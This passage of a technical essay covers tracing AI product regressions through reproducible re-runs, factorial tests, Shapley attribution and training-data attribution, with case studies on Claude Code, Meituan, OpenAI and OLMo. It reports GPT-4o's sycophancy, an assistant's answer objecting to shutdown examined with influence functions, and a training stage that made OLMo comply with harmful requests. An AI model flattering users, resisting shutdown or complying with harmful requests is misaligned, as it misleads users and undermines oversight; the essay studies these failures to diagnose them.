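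Detent's outputs match only if the model, the hardware setup and Detent's own settings stay the same. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) lists similar conditions for identical results, including the chip model, the software versions, the number format and how work is divided among chips. If the refund shop ran its own model, it would have to record all of these in its manifest and use the batch-invariant mode in production. If it turned the mode on only for investigations, the re-runs would match each other but not necessarily the original run.

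No large provider appears to guarantee its API customers identical answers to identical requests. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes batch-invariant software for training and running DeepSeek's models with minimal overhead, but a provider can use such software internally without promising customers repeatable answers. *The Deterministic Seed Your Eval Suite Set That Your Provider Quietly Ignored* (2026), an engineer's blog post on tianpan.co, reports that OpenAI treated seeds as "best-effort" on certain models in mid-2026 and that some other services accepted a seed without using it. It also reports that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 rejects any temperature other than the default, so customers can't set it to zero.

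The refund team can still learn from re-runs on a hosted model. It can reuse the saved answers for the steps before the change, and compare failure rates instead of individual answers for the steps after it. But the provider may have altered the model since the original run, which the team can check by re-running a sample of recorded requests with nothing changed. If 150 of 1,000 requests failed originally and only 90 fail now, something else has changed, and the team can't assume that its re-runs reproduce last month's behavior.

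### Failure attribution at Meituan

*CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Meituan uses re-runs in a working product. Its customer-service agent handles food-delivery complaints in seven regions, including Brazil, Saudi Arabia and Hong Kong. Meituan wanted to replace OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with its own smaller model, which it retrains on that model's mistakes. It therefore needs to know which failures the model caused, because otherwise it might train the model to work around a broken tool.

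An outside language model first inspects conversations for failures, and an independent reviewer has to confirm each one. The system then collects the full conversation, the tool results, the instructions in force and any recent changes to them, and assigns the failure to a cause:

| Cause | Typical evidence | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Model | the error recurs with the same input and working tools | the model trains on a corrected decision |
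| Instructions | a procedure or prompt is wrong, ambiguous or inconsistent | staff revise the text |
| Tools and surrounding software | a request has the wrong format or goes to the wrong place | engineers repair the software |
| Inspection | the evidence doesn't support the verdict, or reviewers disagree | staff discard the verdict and recalibrate the inspection |
| Infrastructure | a timeout, a missing file or a failed write | engineers restore the service |

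Where feasible, the system re-runs the failure, changing only the model, the instructions or the tools each time. A recent change to the instructions doesn't count as the cause just because the failure came soon after it. If the re-runs can't isolate one cause, the system labels the cause as multiple or unknown.

For one of the refund assistant's failures, the team could run the new configuration 20 times, then run it 20 more times for each of three parts, with only that part restored to its old version. Suppose the new configuration fails 18 times as it is, 17 times with the old model, 18 times with the old order lookup, and 4 times with the old instructions. The new instructions are then very likely responsible for this failure. If no single replacement helps, the cause may be a combination of changes or something the team hasn't tested, such as the article index.

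One of Meituan's published cases shows why re-runs are useful. A customer complained that she had paid for desserts from one restaurant but her order had never been confirmed. The agent reported on an older order from another restaurant. It acknowledged her correction but then showed her the older order again. The tool that identifies orders had also kept returning the old one. If engineers re-ran the conversation with the correct order number in the tool's result, they could see whether the model still made the mistake. Jiang and colleagues don't report which cause the system finally assigned.

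They also do not report the share of failures assigned to each cause, how often a re-run was feasible, or how accurate the attributions are. The shares would understate how often the model makes mistakes. If a tool made the first error in a conversation, the system assigns the failure to the tool even if the model made mistakes later, because those later decisions were based on wrong data.

Over the project's five rounds of training, the share of simulated conversations with a confirmed failure fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. But engineers also changed the software around the model between rounds, so retraining may not account for the whole drop. In its live tests, Meituan avoided this problem by running GPT-5.4 at the same time with the same surrounding software, and comparing customer satisfaction only within each period.

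### Side effects and the price of re-runs

A re-run can repeat actions as well as words. If the refund team re-runs a conversation 20 times from just before the assistant issued a refund, the customer may receive 20 refunds. Shah's software doesn't handle real tools with side effects, so its demonstrations use imitation tools that return prepared results.

The simplest imitation tool returns the results saved in the trace. This works only while the new run makes the same requests as the old one. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-ran conversations on τ²-bench, a benchmark with simulated customers, 52 of 56 new model calls had departed from the path of the original run. A tool with only saved results has nothing to return if the searcher sends a new query or the assistant looks up a different order.

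A better substitute is a simulated business with its own orders, refunds and clock. Meituan built one to test new versions of its model, because testing on its live systems would have exposed sensitive data and caused uncontrolled side effects. In the simulation, a refund exists only if the agent calls the refund tool. Repeating a request doesn't issue a second refund, and a pending review finishes only when the simulated clock reaches the right time. But Jiang and colleagues haven't yet measured how closely the simulated customers and tools resemble the real ones. If the real order lookup sometimes returns old data and the simulated one never does, a re-run may wrongly rule out the lookup as the cause of a failure.

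Re-runs also cost money, and detecting a small effect takes many of them. The formula for comparing two proportions gives about 12 runs per version to detect a fall in the failure rate from 80% to 30%, but about 290 to detect a fall from 80% to 70%. For an assistant that answers in two or three model calls, even 290 runs may cost only a few dollars.

Long runs cost much more to test. The laboratory session described earlier made 148 model calls and cost $15.45. Testing every call with 20 continuations would take 2,960 continuations, each covering about half of the session on average, and would cost about $23,000 in total. The actual cost would be higher because the later calls have longer inputs and are part of more continuations. The team would also have to repeat or simulate the physical experiments. If the team used the trace to choose the three most suspicious calls, 20 continuations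 of each would cost at most about $930. Shapley values require even more runs. Even for the eight-step refund run, averaging over 50 orders with ten continuations at each stage would take about 4,000 runs.

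## Separating the effects of several changes made together

The refund team can replay one conversation and find that the old instructions would have prevented a wrong answer. That doesn't explain why the assistant's success rate fell from 92% to 85%, because other wrong answers may have had other causes. To explain the drop, the team has to measure the success rate of configurations with only some of the changes.

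The team's three changes, to the prompt, the index and the model, give eight possible configurations. Suppose the team restores each one, runs a large set of test questions through it, and gets these results:

| Changes in force | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 92% |
| Prompt | 91% |
| Index | 92% |
| Model | 93% |
| Prompt and index | 86% |
| Prompt and model | 90% |
| Index and model | 93% |
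| All three | 85% |

The new prompt alone lowers the score by one point and the new index alone doesn't change it, but together they lower it by six. This could happen if the old prompt included an instruction to follow the newest article when two articles disagree, and an engineer deleted it to shorten the prompt. The deletion would do little harm while the index contained few outdated articles, but more once the rebuild brought more of them back. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that two changes together have an effect that differs from the sum of their separate effects.

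A team would rarely start by testing all eight configurations, since other methods need fewer tests. We can use the full table to check what each of those methods would find.

### Searching an ordered history

If the team has an ordered list of its changes, it can use bisection to find the one that caused the fault. It tests the configuration halfway through the list. If the fault is already present, the change that caused it is in the first half of the list, and otherwise it is in the second. The team then tests the middle of that half, and repeats this until one change is left. This takes about log₂ n tests for n changes, or about seven for 100.

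Git's built-in `bisect` command helps find the commit that changed a program's behavior, but it covers only the files that a team keeps in Git. For an AI product, the list of changes to search also has to include prompt versions, index snapshots and settings. The team may also be unable to restore an old model that its provider has withdrawn.

Bisection assumes that a single change caused the fault, that every later version has the fault too, and that each test gives the right result. A bug that crashes a program on every run usually meets these conditions, but a seven-point fall in a success rate may not.

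Chance can mislead the search. Suppose the team sets a passing score between 85% and 92% and calls every configuration that scores above it good. With about 130 test questions, each verdict is right 90% of the time, so all seven verdicts are right in only 0.9⁷ ≈ 48% of searches. After one wrong verdict, the search stays in the wrong half. To have a 95% chance of finding the right change, each verdict must be right 99.3% of the time, which takes about 480 questions per test. The team should also retest the suspected change and the version just before it on new questions.

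Interactions cause trouble even without any noise. The next table shows the refund assistant's scores for each order in which the team could have made its three changes, and how much the score moved at each change:

| Order | Scores along the way | Prompt | Index | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt, index, model | 92, 91, 86, 85 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
| Prompt, model, index | 92, 91, 90, 85 | −1 | −5 | −1 |
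| Index, prompt, model | 92, 92, 86, 85 | −6 | 0 | −1 |
| Index, model, prompt | 92, 92, 93, 85 | −8 | 0 | +1 |
| Model, prompt, index | 92, 93, 90, 85 | −3 | −5 | +1 |
| Model, index, prompt | 92, 93, 93, 85 | −8 | 0 | +1 |

With the pass/fail threshold at 88.5%, bisection identifies whichever of the index and prompt changes came later, which is the index in three of the six orders and the prompt in the other three. An engineer who edited the prompt on Monday would escape blame if a colleague rebuilt the index on Tuesday, even though the product would contain the same two changes in either order.

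### One change at a time

The team can ignore the history and test each change separately. It can add the change to the old configuration, or revert it from the new one:

| Change | Effect of adding it to the old configuration | Effect of reverting it from the new one |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −1 | +8 |
| Index | 0 | +5 |
| Model | +1 | +1 |

The effects of the three additions sum to zero, so they explain none of the 7-point fall. The effects of the three reverts sum to 14 points, twice the fall. If the changes acted independently, the additions would sum to −7 and the reverts to +7, so a mismatch too large to be chance suggests that the changes interact.

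Reverts work well for finding changes that do harm only in combination, because undoing either one stops the harm. But they miss changes that can each cause the harm alone. In the earlier example of the customer who got the wrong return limit, removing one outdated article didn't help because the other was still there. Additions have the opposite strengths. They would reveal each outdated article, but they show little effect from the new prompt and none from the new index.

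Doing both for k changes takes 2k + 2 configurations, including the old and the new one. For three changes, that is all eight possible combinations. For ten, it is 22 of 1,024.

If the team has time for only one set of tests, it should usually run the reverts, since each one is also a possible fix. Here, reverting the prompt brings the assistant to 93%, one percentage point higher than before the decline.

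### Testing every combination

A full factorial test measures all 2ᵏ configurations of k changes, as in the first table. The team can then calculate each interaction. For the prompt and the index, under the old model, it is

86 − 91 − 92 + 92 = −5.

With the new model, the same calculation gives 85 − 90 − 93 + 93 = −5, so the upgrade didn't affect this interaction. The prompt and the model have an interaction of −2, and the index and the model have none. If P, I and M are 1 when a change is in force and 0 when it isn't, one formula reproduces all eight scores:

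success rate = 92 − P + M − 5PI − 2PM.

Real measurements would be noisier. With an independent sample of 320 questions for each configuration, or 2,560 graded answers in total, the estimate of the prompt–index interaction has a 95% margin of error of about ±4.6 points, so an interaction of −5 points would be barely distinguishable from chance. Using the same questions in every configuration will usually make the margin smaller.

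The number of configurations doubles with every additional change, so testing every combination of ten changes on 320 questions would take about 328,000 graded answers. Statisticians often test only a chosen part of the combinations, called a fractional factorial design, but this can confuse one effect with another. Suppose the refund team tests only the four configurations with an even number of changes. The two with the new model score 90% and 93%, averaging 91.5%, and the two without it score 92% and 86%, averaging 89%. The upgrade seems to add 2.5 points, but its average effect in the full table is zero. The 2.5 points come from the prompt–index interaction, which lowered the average of the group without the new model.

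Some combinations can't be tested. For example, a new embedding model can't search vectors that the old one produced, so the team has to treat replacing the model and rebuilding its index as one change.

A team can also run a factorial test on live traffic. The software randomly assigns each customer the old or new prompt, and does the same separately for the index and the model. At 10,000 requests a day, each of the eight configurations gets about 1,250, and the mix of questions differs between them only by chance. The team doesn't have to restore anything, but it has to plan the test before releasing the changes, save the manifest's hash with every answer, and accept that some customers will get worse answers for a few days.

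### Dividing the blame

People often want one number per change, with the numbers adding up to the whole decline. The Shapley value, which Shah's replay software calculates for the steps of a single run, also works for changes to a product. Averaged over the six orders in the earlier table, the prompt's share of the drop is (1 + 1 + 6 + 8 + 3 + 8)/6 = 4.5 points, the index's is 15/6 = 2.5 points, and the model's is zero.

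One can also calculate the shares without listing the orders. Let v(S) be the drop that a set of changes S causes. The share of change i is

φᵢ = the sum, over every set S that doesn't contain i, of [|S|! (k − |S| − 1)! / k!] × [v(S with i added) − v(S)].

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the changes in S come before i. For the prompt, the formula gives

φ = ⅓ × (92 − 91) + ⅙ × (92 − 86) + ⅙ × (93 − 90) + ⅓ × (93 − 85) = 4.5.

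*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduced this as a general method for explaining why a model performs worse in a new setting. The paper cites a narrower 2021 version by Wu and colleagues, which handled only categorical variables and only changes in each variable's own distribution. In the 2023 version, the model stays the same and the data change, so the causes might be a shift in patients' ages or in how vital signs depend on age. The shares always add up to the total change in performance, and anything that stayed the same gets a share of zero.

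Unlike the refund team, Zhang and colleagues can't change only one thing, such as the ages of a hospital's patients, and observe the results. They estimate those results by giving more weight to some of the existing records and less to others. The method requires a diagram of which variables affect which, and the answer depends on that diagram. In their example, the same change in a model's error calls for opposite attributions depending on which of two variables causes the other.

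In one test, researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at hospitals in the American Midwest and applied it in the South. They had removed some older patients from the Midwestern data, so they knew that age was one of the causes of any change in performance. Their method attributed 29.5% of the increase in error to age. When they trained a new model with more data on older patients, the gap in performance between the regions shrank by 36.6%. This is more than the share attributed to age, though a retrained model may differ in other ways too.

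In the refund example, there is a larger gap between a change's share of the blame and what reverting it recovers. The prompt's share is 4.5 points, but reverting it recovers eight points. The index's share is 2.5 points, but undoing the rebuild as well would gain nothing, because with the old prompt restored, the assistant gets 93% with either index. Undoing the rebuild would also remove the new articles.

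The model's share of zero is also misleading, because the upgrade adds a point under the old prompt and subtracts one under the new prompt, and the two effects cancel in the average. The best repair may not be among the eight configurations. If the deleted sentence about the newest article was the problem, the team could restore it and keep the rest of the new prompt.

These shares are also uncertain. With 320 questions per configuration, each share has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, so the index's share could be close to zero. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 2,000 questions per configuration.

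### Interactions between real components

How often do components interact this strongly? Nobody seems to have counted, but there are clear examples. One comes from the relevance graders described earlier, which worked from either a simple prompt or a rubric. This table shows how often the grades matched human ones exactly on a 2019 set of search queries:

| | GPT-4o Mini | GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|
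| Simple prompt | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Rubric | 39.0% | 45.1% |

The newer model was 20 points worse with the simple prompt and six points better with the rubric. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* found the same pattern on queries from 2020, though the gain with the rubric was only one point. A team that tested the upgrade with only one of the two methods would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

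*RAGExplorer* (Tian, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes software that runs every combination of the retrieval components a user selects and shows the failures of any two combinations side by side. In one case study, an expert used questions from a collection of 2,556 about news articles to compare small and large versions of an embedding model and of a reranker, the program that puts the retrieved passages in their final order. The two small models together scored 59% and the two large ones 55%, though the expert had expected the large pair to do best. The large embedding model fetched many passages that resembled the question without answering it, and the large reranker then put some of them above the right evidence.

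The large embedding model might do just as much harm with the small reranker, so the four-point gap doesn't prove an interaction. The scores of the two mixed pairs would show whether it does. The expert later scored 60% with a medium-sized embedding model, the small reranker and shorter passages. If all 2,556 questions were used, chance could easily explain this setup's one-point lead over the small pair.

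The same software also showed that two configurations can have nearly equal scores but different faults. Another expert varied how much text neighboring passages share, which hardly affected average accuracy. With no shared text, however, the first search found the right evidence more often but also more often ranked it too low for the model to receive it. This difference was not visible in the average scores. Tian and colleagues describe how seeing it led the expert to try adding a reranker, which might turn the improved search into better answers.

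### Three changes to Claude Code

When Claude Code got worse in spring 2026, three changes had reached different users at different times. In a planned test, the team would have decided who got which change. On March 4, Anthropic made the first change, lowering the default reasoning effort, the setting for how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, the model sometimes thought so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less capable. Users soon complained, but most kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to find. Anthropic reversed the change on April 7.

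On March 26, Anthropic tried to make it cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for over an hour. By then, its servers no longer have a cached copy of the conversation and must process everything again, so the new code deleted old reasoning to shorten the text. It was supposed to do this once, but a bug made it do so at every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning. Claude therefore had less and less of a record of why it had made earlier choices. The deletions also prevented later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

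The third change came on April 16, along with the new model Opus 4.7, which tended to write at length. Anthropic told the model to use at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more. It removed this instruction on April 20. Combining the dates gives five periods:

| Dates in 2026 | Faulty changes in force |
|---|---|
| March 4 to 25 | lower effort |
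| March 26 to April 7 | lower effort and the caching bug |
| April 7 to 10 | the caching bug |
| April 10 to 16 | none of the three |
| April 16 to 20 | the word limits |

Even within one period, the problems affected users differently. On April 1, a user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed neither problem, while others had one or both. This resembles a factorial test, but Anthropic hadn't assigned users to the groups at random. Users who change default settings or leave long sessions open may also have harder tasks.

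Two unrelated experiments hid the caching bug from Anthropic's engineers. One concerned how its internal servers queued messages. The other changed how Claude Code displays its reasoning, which happened to suppress the bug in most command-line sessions, even when the engineers tested a version meant for the public. The bug therefore interacted with the display change, doing harm only where that change was absent, while the engineers mostly tested where it was present. They took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The faulty code had already passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test.

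The engineers found the effect of the word limits by ablation, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. The 3% drop appeared in one evaluation, with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Several weeks of tests before the release had shown no decline.

Line-by-line ablation amounts to reverting one change at a time, so it has the same weakness. If two lines each do the same damage, removing either one changes nothing. It also produces many comparisons. With 50 lines and five evaluations, a team should expect 12 or 13 false alarms at the 5% level. Here, the drop appeared with two different models, so chance is a less likely explanation. Anthropic says the instruction did damage in combination with other prompt changes, but doesn't say which ones.

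Outsiders can't work out how much each of the three changes contributed, because Anthropic gave a measured effect for only one. Other estimates vary widely. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the head of a cybersecurity firm, who said his team had measured a 47% drop in Claude's code quality. That figure combines defects, security problems and unfinished tasks, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's 3%.

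Some of the outside evidence was weaker than it looked. On April 12, the operator of the BridgeBench benchmark announced that Opus 4.6's score had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3%. But the first test had six tasks and the second had 30, according to VentureBeat (2026). The researcher Paul Calcraft pointed out that on the six shared tasks the score had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%, mostly because of one result. The announcement also came when none of Anthropic's three changes was in force.

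Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations for each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, and to have more of its staff use the same version of Claude Code as the public. It will gradually introduce changes that might make the model less capable. If it randomly chooses which users get a change first, it can compare them directly with everyone else.

### The outside audit

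Three weeks before Anthropic published its explanation, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director in the AI group at the chipmaker AMD, filed a long complaint on GitHub. It presented an analysis of 6,852 Claude Code sessions containing 234,760 tool calls. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the full text from the logs of the programmer benvanik, who also published it as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026).

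The audit measured how Claude worked, not whether its code was correct. From January 30 to February 12, Claude read 6.6 files for every edit. From March 8 to 23, it read 2.0, and a third of its edits were to files it hadn't recently read. The user interrupted Claude about six times as often as before. The audit also estimated that Claude's reasoning had become 67% shorter by late February.

The audit linked the decline to an update that hid Claude's reasoning from users. The update reached 1.5% of the reasoning blocks in the logs on March 5 and all of them by March 12. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, replied that this update changed only the display. He attributed the shorter reasoning to two other changes. Opus 4.6 launched on February 9 with adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think, and the default effort dropped to medium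 in early March.

The audit's own figures support Cherny on the hidden reasoning, since most of the estimated drop in reasoning came before the update. But hiding the reasoning can't explain why Claude read fewer files before editing, because the logs contain those actions either way. The audit's author also rejected Cherny's explanation, saying that the decline persisted at maximum effort with adaptive thinking turned off.

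The workload had changed as well. In February, the user ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a project. In early March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects, some with agents that started other agents. The audit acknowledges this when it discusses costs, but doesn't separate the new work from the old when it compares Claude's behavior. Its baseline is also small, with roughly 1,200 edits compared with almost 15,000 in the later period. The weekly ratio of reads to edits had already fallen from 21.8 to 6.3 by the first full week of February, before adaptive thinking launched.

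The audit and Anthropic's explanation also differ on when the trouble began. The audit dates it to mid-February, but the first change Anthropic lists came on March 4. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) says the symptoms in the audit closely match Anthropic's three causes. That is fair for March, but none of the three can explain a decline in February.

Adaptive thinking might explain some of it. After reading five transcripts from a different user, bcherny confirmed that every request used high effort. Claude did no reasoning in the turns where it invented facts, but its answers were correct in the turns where it reasoned at length. He suggested turning adaptive thinking off while the team investigated. The user tried this and reported similarly poor results. Anthropic's later explanation doesn't list adaptive thinking as a cause.

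The audit suggested that Anthropic might be rationing reasoning when its servers were busy. Anthropic's staff denied lowering the quality of its models to cope with demand, and the audit's test of this idea was inconclusive. After March 8, estimated reasoning was 18% shorter outside working hours than during them, but two of the lowest points came in the early evening, when many Americans are online.

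The user could have separated some of these explanations by giving Claude the same 100 tasks under four configurations, with adaptive thinking on or off and effort at medium or high. This would have kept the workload constant, but it would not have shown whether something else on Anthropic's servers had changed since January, because a customer can't restore the servers to their earlier state.

### GPT-4o and changes that each looked good

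Changes to a model's training can also interact. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used ChatGPT model, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company often tests many small training adjustments separately and then combines them in one model.

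An OpenAI update to ChatGPT combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic.

OpenAI's explanation concerns reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which several reward signals score the model's answers and the model becomes more likely to give high-scoring ones. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

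Changes that are harmless separately can be harmful together. Suppose the original signals score an honest answer three points above a flattering one, and two adjustments each shift the difference two points toward flattery. The honest answer still scores one point higher with either adjustment alone, but with both, the flattering answer scores one point higher and training pushes the model toward it. The effects on the score add up, but the behavior changes only when the flattering answer scores higher, so testing each adjustment separately would not reveal the problem.

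OpenAI had also tested the combined model, so separate testing can't be the only reason it missed the problem. The combined model did well on standard evaluations, and the small number of users in a trial seemed to like it. None of the evaluations OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. The trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that the new reward signal used, so it was poorly suited to revealing that people were rewarding flattery. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the model because of the positive results from users.

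A full factorial test would have had the same weakness, because all eight versions of GPT-4o would have scored well as long as nobody measured sycophancy. It would also have been far more expensive than testing eight versions of a prompt, because each combination of training changes requires training another model. OpenAI did not publish results for the separate combinations, and it described its explanation as a belief rather than a finding. It also said it had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect.

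OpenAI could repair the product without knowing how much each adjustment had contributed to the problem. The update had reached all users on Friday, April 25. Late on Sunday, engineers edited the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. The rollback removed the useful adjustments along with the harmful combination.

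## Tracing a learned behavior back to training

Tests of different configurations can show that a new model made a product worse, but they can't show why the model behaves differently, because they treat it as a single part. To find that out, its developer has to look at its training. Lineage records link the hash of the model's weights to a training run, and the run to every dataset and reward signal it used. They can't show which of these produced a particular behavior, because training combines their effects.

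During training, software repeatedly takes a batch of examples, measures the model's loss (its error on those examples), and shifts nearly all the weights slightly to reduce it. After k steps,

final weights = starting weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + gₖ),

where η is the step size and each g is the gradient for one batch, the direction in which changing the weights raises that batch's loss fastest. This looks like a sum that one could take apart. But the software computes each gradient at the current weights, which depend on all the earlier batches. If a developer left out the tenth batch, every later term would change too.

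The direct test is to retrain the model without the suspected data. This can take as much compute as the original training, so investigators first need to narrow down which data to remove.

### OpenAI's goblins

In November 2025, after OpenAI launched GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI's staff checked its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The staff needed answers from before and after the launch to measure this change, which seemed harmless.

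With GPT-5.4, mentions of the creatures became even more common, and this time the staff could connect them to the personality setting that users could choose for ChatGPT. The "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt asked for playful language, produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. It averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT. This calculation required a record of the personality used for each response.

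The Nerdy prompt explained some of the whimsy, but mentions of goblins also seemed to increase from one model to the next, so the team suspected the training. The team used Codex to compare reinforcement learning outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs for the same task that didn't. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it tended to score the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This comparison required saved training outputs, matched by task, and a separate score from each reward, since the total reward alone would not have shown the pattern.

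That reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, yet goblins also appeared without it. The team therefore tracked how often goblins came up during training, with and without the prompt, and found that both rates rose by nearly the same proportion. Finally, it searched GPT-5.5's supervised fine-tuning data, which consists of example answers the model learns to imitate, and found many examples containing goblins or gremlins. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most uses of frogs were legitimate. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which a reward favors a playful style, the model produces more goblins, and some of its outputs become training examples that reinforce the habit.

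Much of this evidence is correlational. OpenAI doesn't report training a model without the Nerdy reward to see whether the goblins disappeared. It also doesn't give the number of audited datasets, but the smallest number that yields 76.2% is 21, with the reward favoring the creatures in 16. If the reward had no relation to the creatures, a split at least that lopsided in their favor would occur about 1.3% of the time. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a more plausible one if the team compared many rewards. The parallel rise with and without the prompt fits the idea that the habit spread, but another part of training could have raised both rates. The fine-tuning examples show one way goblins could have reached GPT-5.5, but not how many came from those examples.

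Mentions fell after OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. Removing a setting that accounted for two-thirds of the mentions would reduce them whatever the cause, so the drop doesn't test the explanation.

OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the team found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, but it still mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. As a stopgap, OpenAI added a line to Codex's instructions that told the model never to mention goblins, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant, The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports. A forward query from the affected outputs could have listed every model being trained on them, but only after someone knew they were a problem.

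### Influence functions

OpenAI's team could search for a word. For behaviors without such an obvious marker, researchers use training data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a method from statistics that predicts the result of leaving out one example without retraining. For a training example z, one of n, the predicted change in the loss on some output is

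(1/n) × ∇L(output)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here ∇L(z) is the gradient for the training example. Without that example, the weights would move in this direction, because training would no longer work to keep the example's loss low. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the total loss curves as the weights move. Its inverse makes the shift large where moving the weights would raise the loss on the other examples only a little, and small where it would raise that loss a lot. Multiplying by the gradient for the output converts the shift into a change in the output's loss. If the output is the wrong answer "30 days", a large positive result means that the model would have been less likely to give it without the example.

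A model with a single weight shows how the approximation works. Suppose it has to fit the numbers 4, 6 and 11, and its loss on each is half the squared distance. The best weight is the average, 7. The curvature is 1 and the gradient for 11 is 7 − 11 = −4, so the formula predicts that leaving out 11 will move the weight by −4/3, to 5.67. The true new weight is 5, the average of 4 and 6. The prediction is off because the formula extrapolates from a tiny change in how much the example counts. With 1,000 numbers, the predicted shift would be off by only 0.1%.

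The Hessian H has an entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with seven billion weights. Koh and Liang avoided writing it out by computing only its product with a gradient, and their predictions closely matched the results of retraining on small image classifiers. But the theory assumes that training has reached the lowest possible loss and that the loss has a simple bowl shape, and neither is true of large language models.

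*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to models with up to 52 billion weights by using EK-FAC, which approximates H with much smaller matrices. One test looked for the training texts that most influenced an answer in which an AI assistant objected to being shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the top texts only shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing". For the largest model, the top texts shared the answer's theme, and the most influential was a scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay.

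Grosse and colleagues acknowledged that they had searched only a fraction of the training text and studied only pretraining, the first and longest stage. Their method therefore could not have traced a habit the model learned from rewards later in training. They also noted that influence functions for neural networks poorly match the results of actual retraining. Influence was spread over many texts, so even a perfect ranking might not narrow the cause to a few of them.

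### Searching the training text

Searching the training data for text that the model has produced takes much less computation. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes such a search for OLMo, a family of models whose training data is public. For the largest model, the search covers 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens.

The software sorts every position in this text alphabetically by the words that follow. Finding a phrase in a sorted list of 4.6 trillion entries takes about 42 comparisons, because each one halves the part left to search. OLMoTrace finds the longest passages of an answer that occur word for word in the data and keeps the most distinctive ones, about 23 for an answer of typical length. It then fetches up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by relevance. This takes about 4.5 seconds.

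Liu and colleagues warn against treating these documents as causes of the answer. If a refund model writes "within 30 days of purchase", thousands of web pages will match, whether or not any of them affected the answer. *DataDignity* (2026) makes the same point about searches by meaning, since a document that closely resembles an answer may not be the one that supplied the crucial fact.

Exact matching can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens but badly on those longer than 15, because each new name interrupts the match. Text search also can't find a reward signal, which leaves no text of its own in the data, although it can find mentions of goblins in fine-tuning examples.

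### Removing the suspects and retraining

The best way to check an attribution is to remove the data identified as the cause, retrain the model and measure the behavior again. Several researchers did this in 2026, with very different results.

Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, examined a regression in OLMo 2 7B. The model had learned to refuse harmful requests, but after a later stage of training with direct preference optimization (DPO), it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. DPO trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one.

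The researchers recorded the model's internal activity for responses from before and after this stage, and averaged the differences into a "probe". They then looked for training pairs in which the preferred response differed from the rejected one in a similar way. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused. They tried three changes to the data, retraining the model each time:

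| Change to the 378,000 training pairs | Reduction in harmful answers |
|---|---|
| Remove the 30,000 pairs that the probe ranked highest | 63% |
| Swap "preferred" and "rejected" in those 30,000 pairs | 78% |
| Remove the data from the four worst of the 20 models that wrote the responses | 84% |

Once the researchers had built the probe, scoring all the data cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method and $500 for a language model that read every pair. The third change required only a record of which model wrote each response, not a ranking of individual pairs. It may have removed more data than the first change, so the two percentages may reflect cuts of different sizes. Ai2, the institute that develops OLMo, points out that outsiders could run such tests because it publishes the individual responses.

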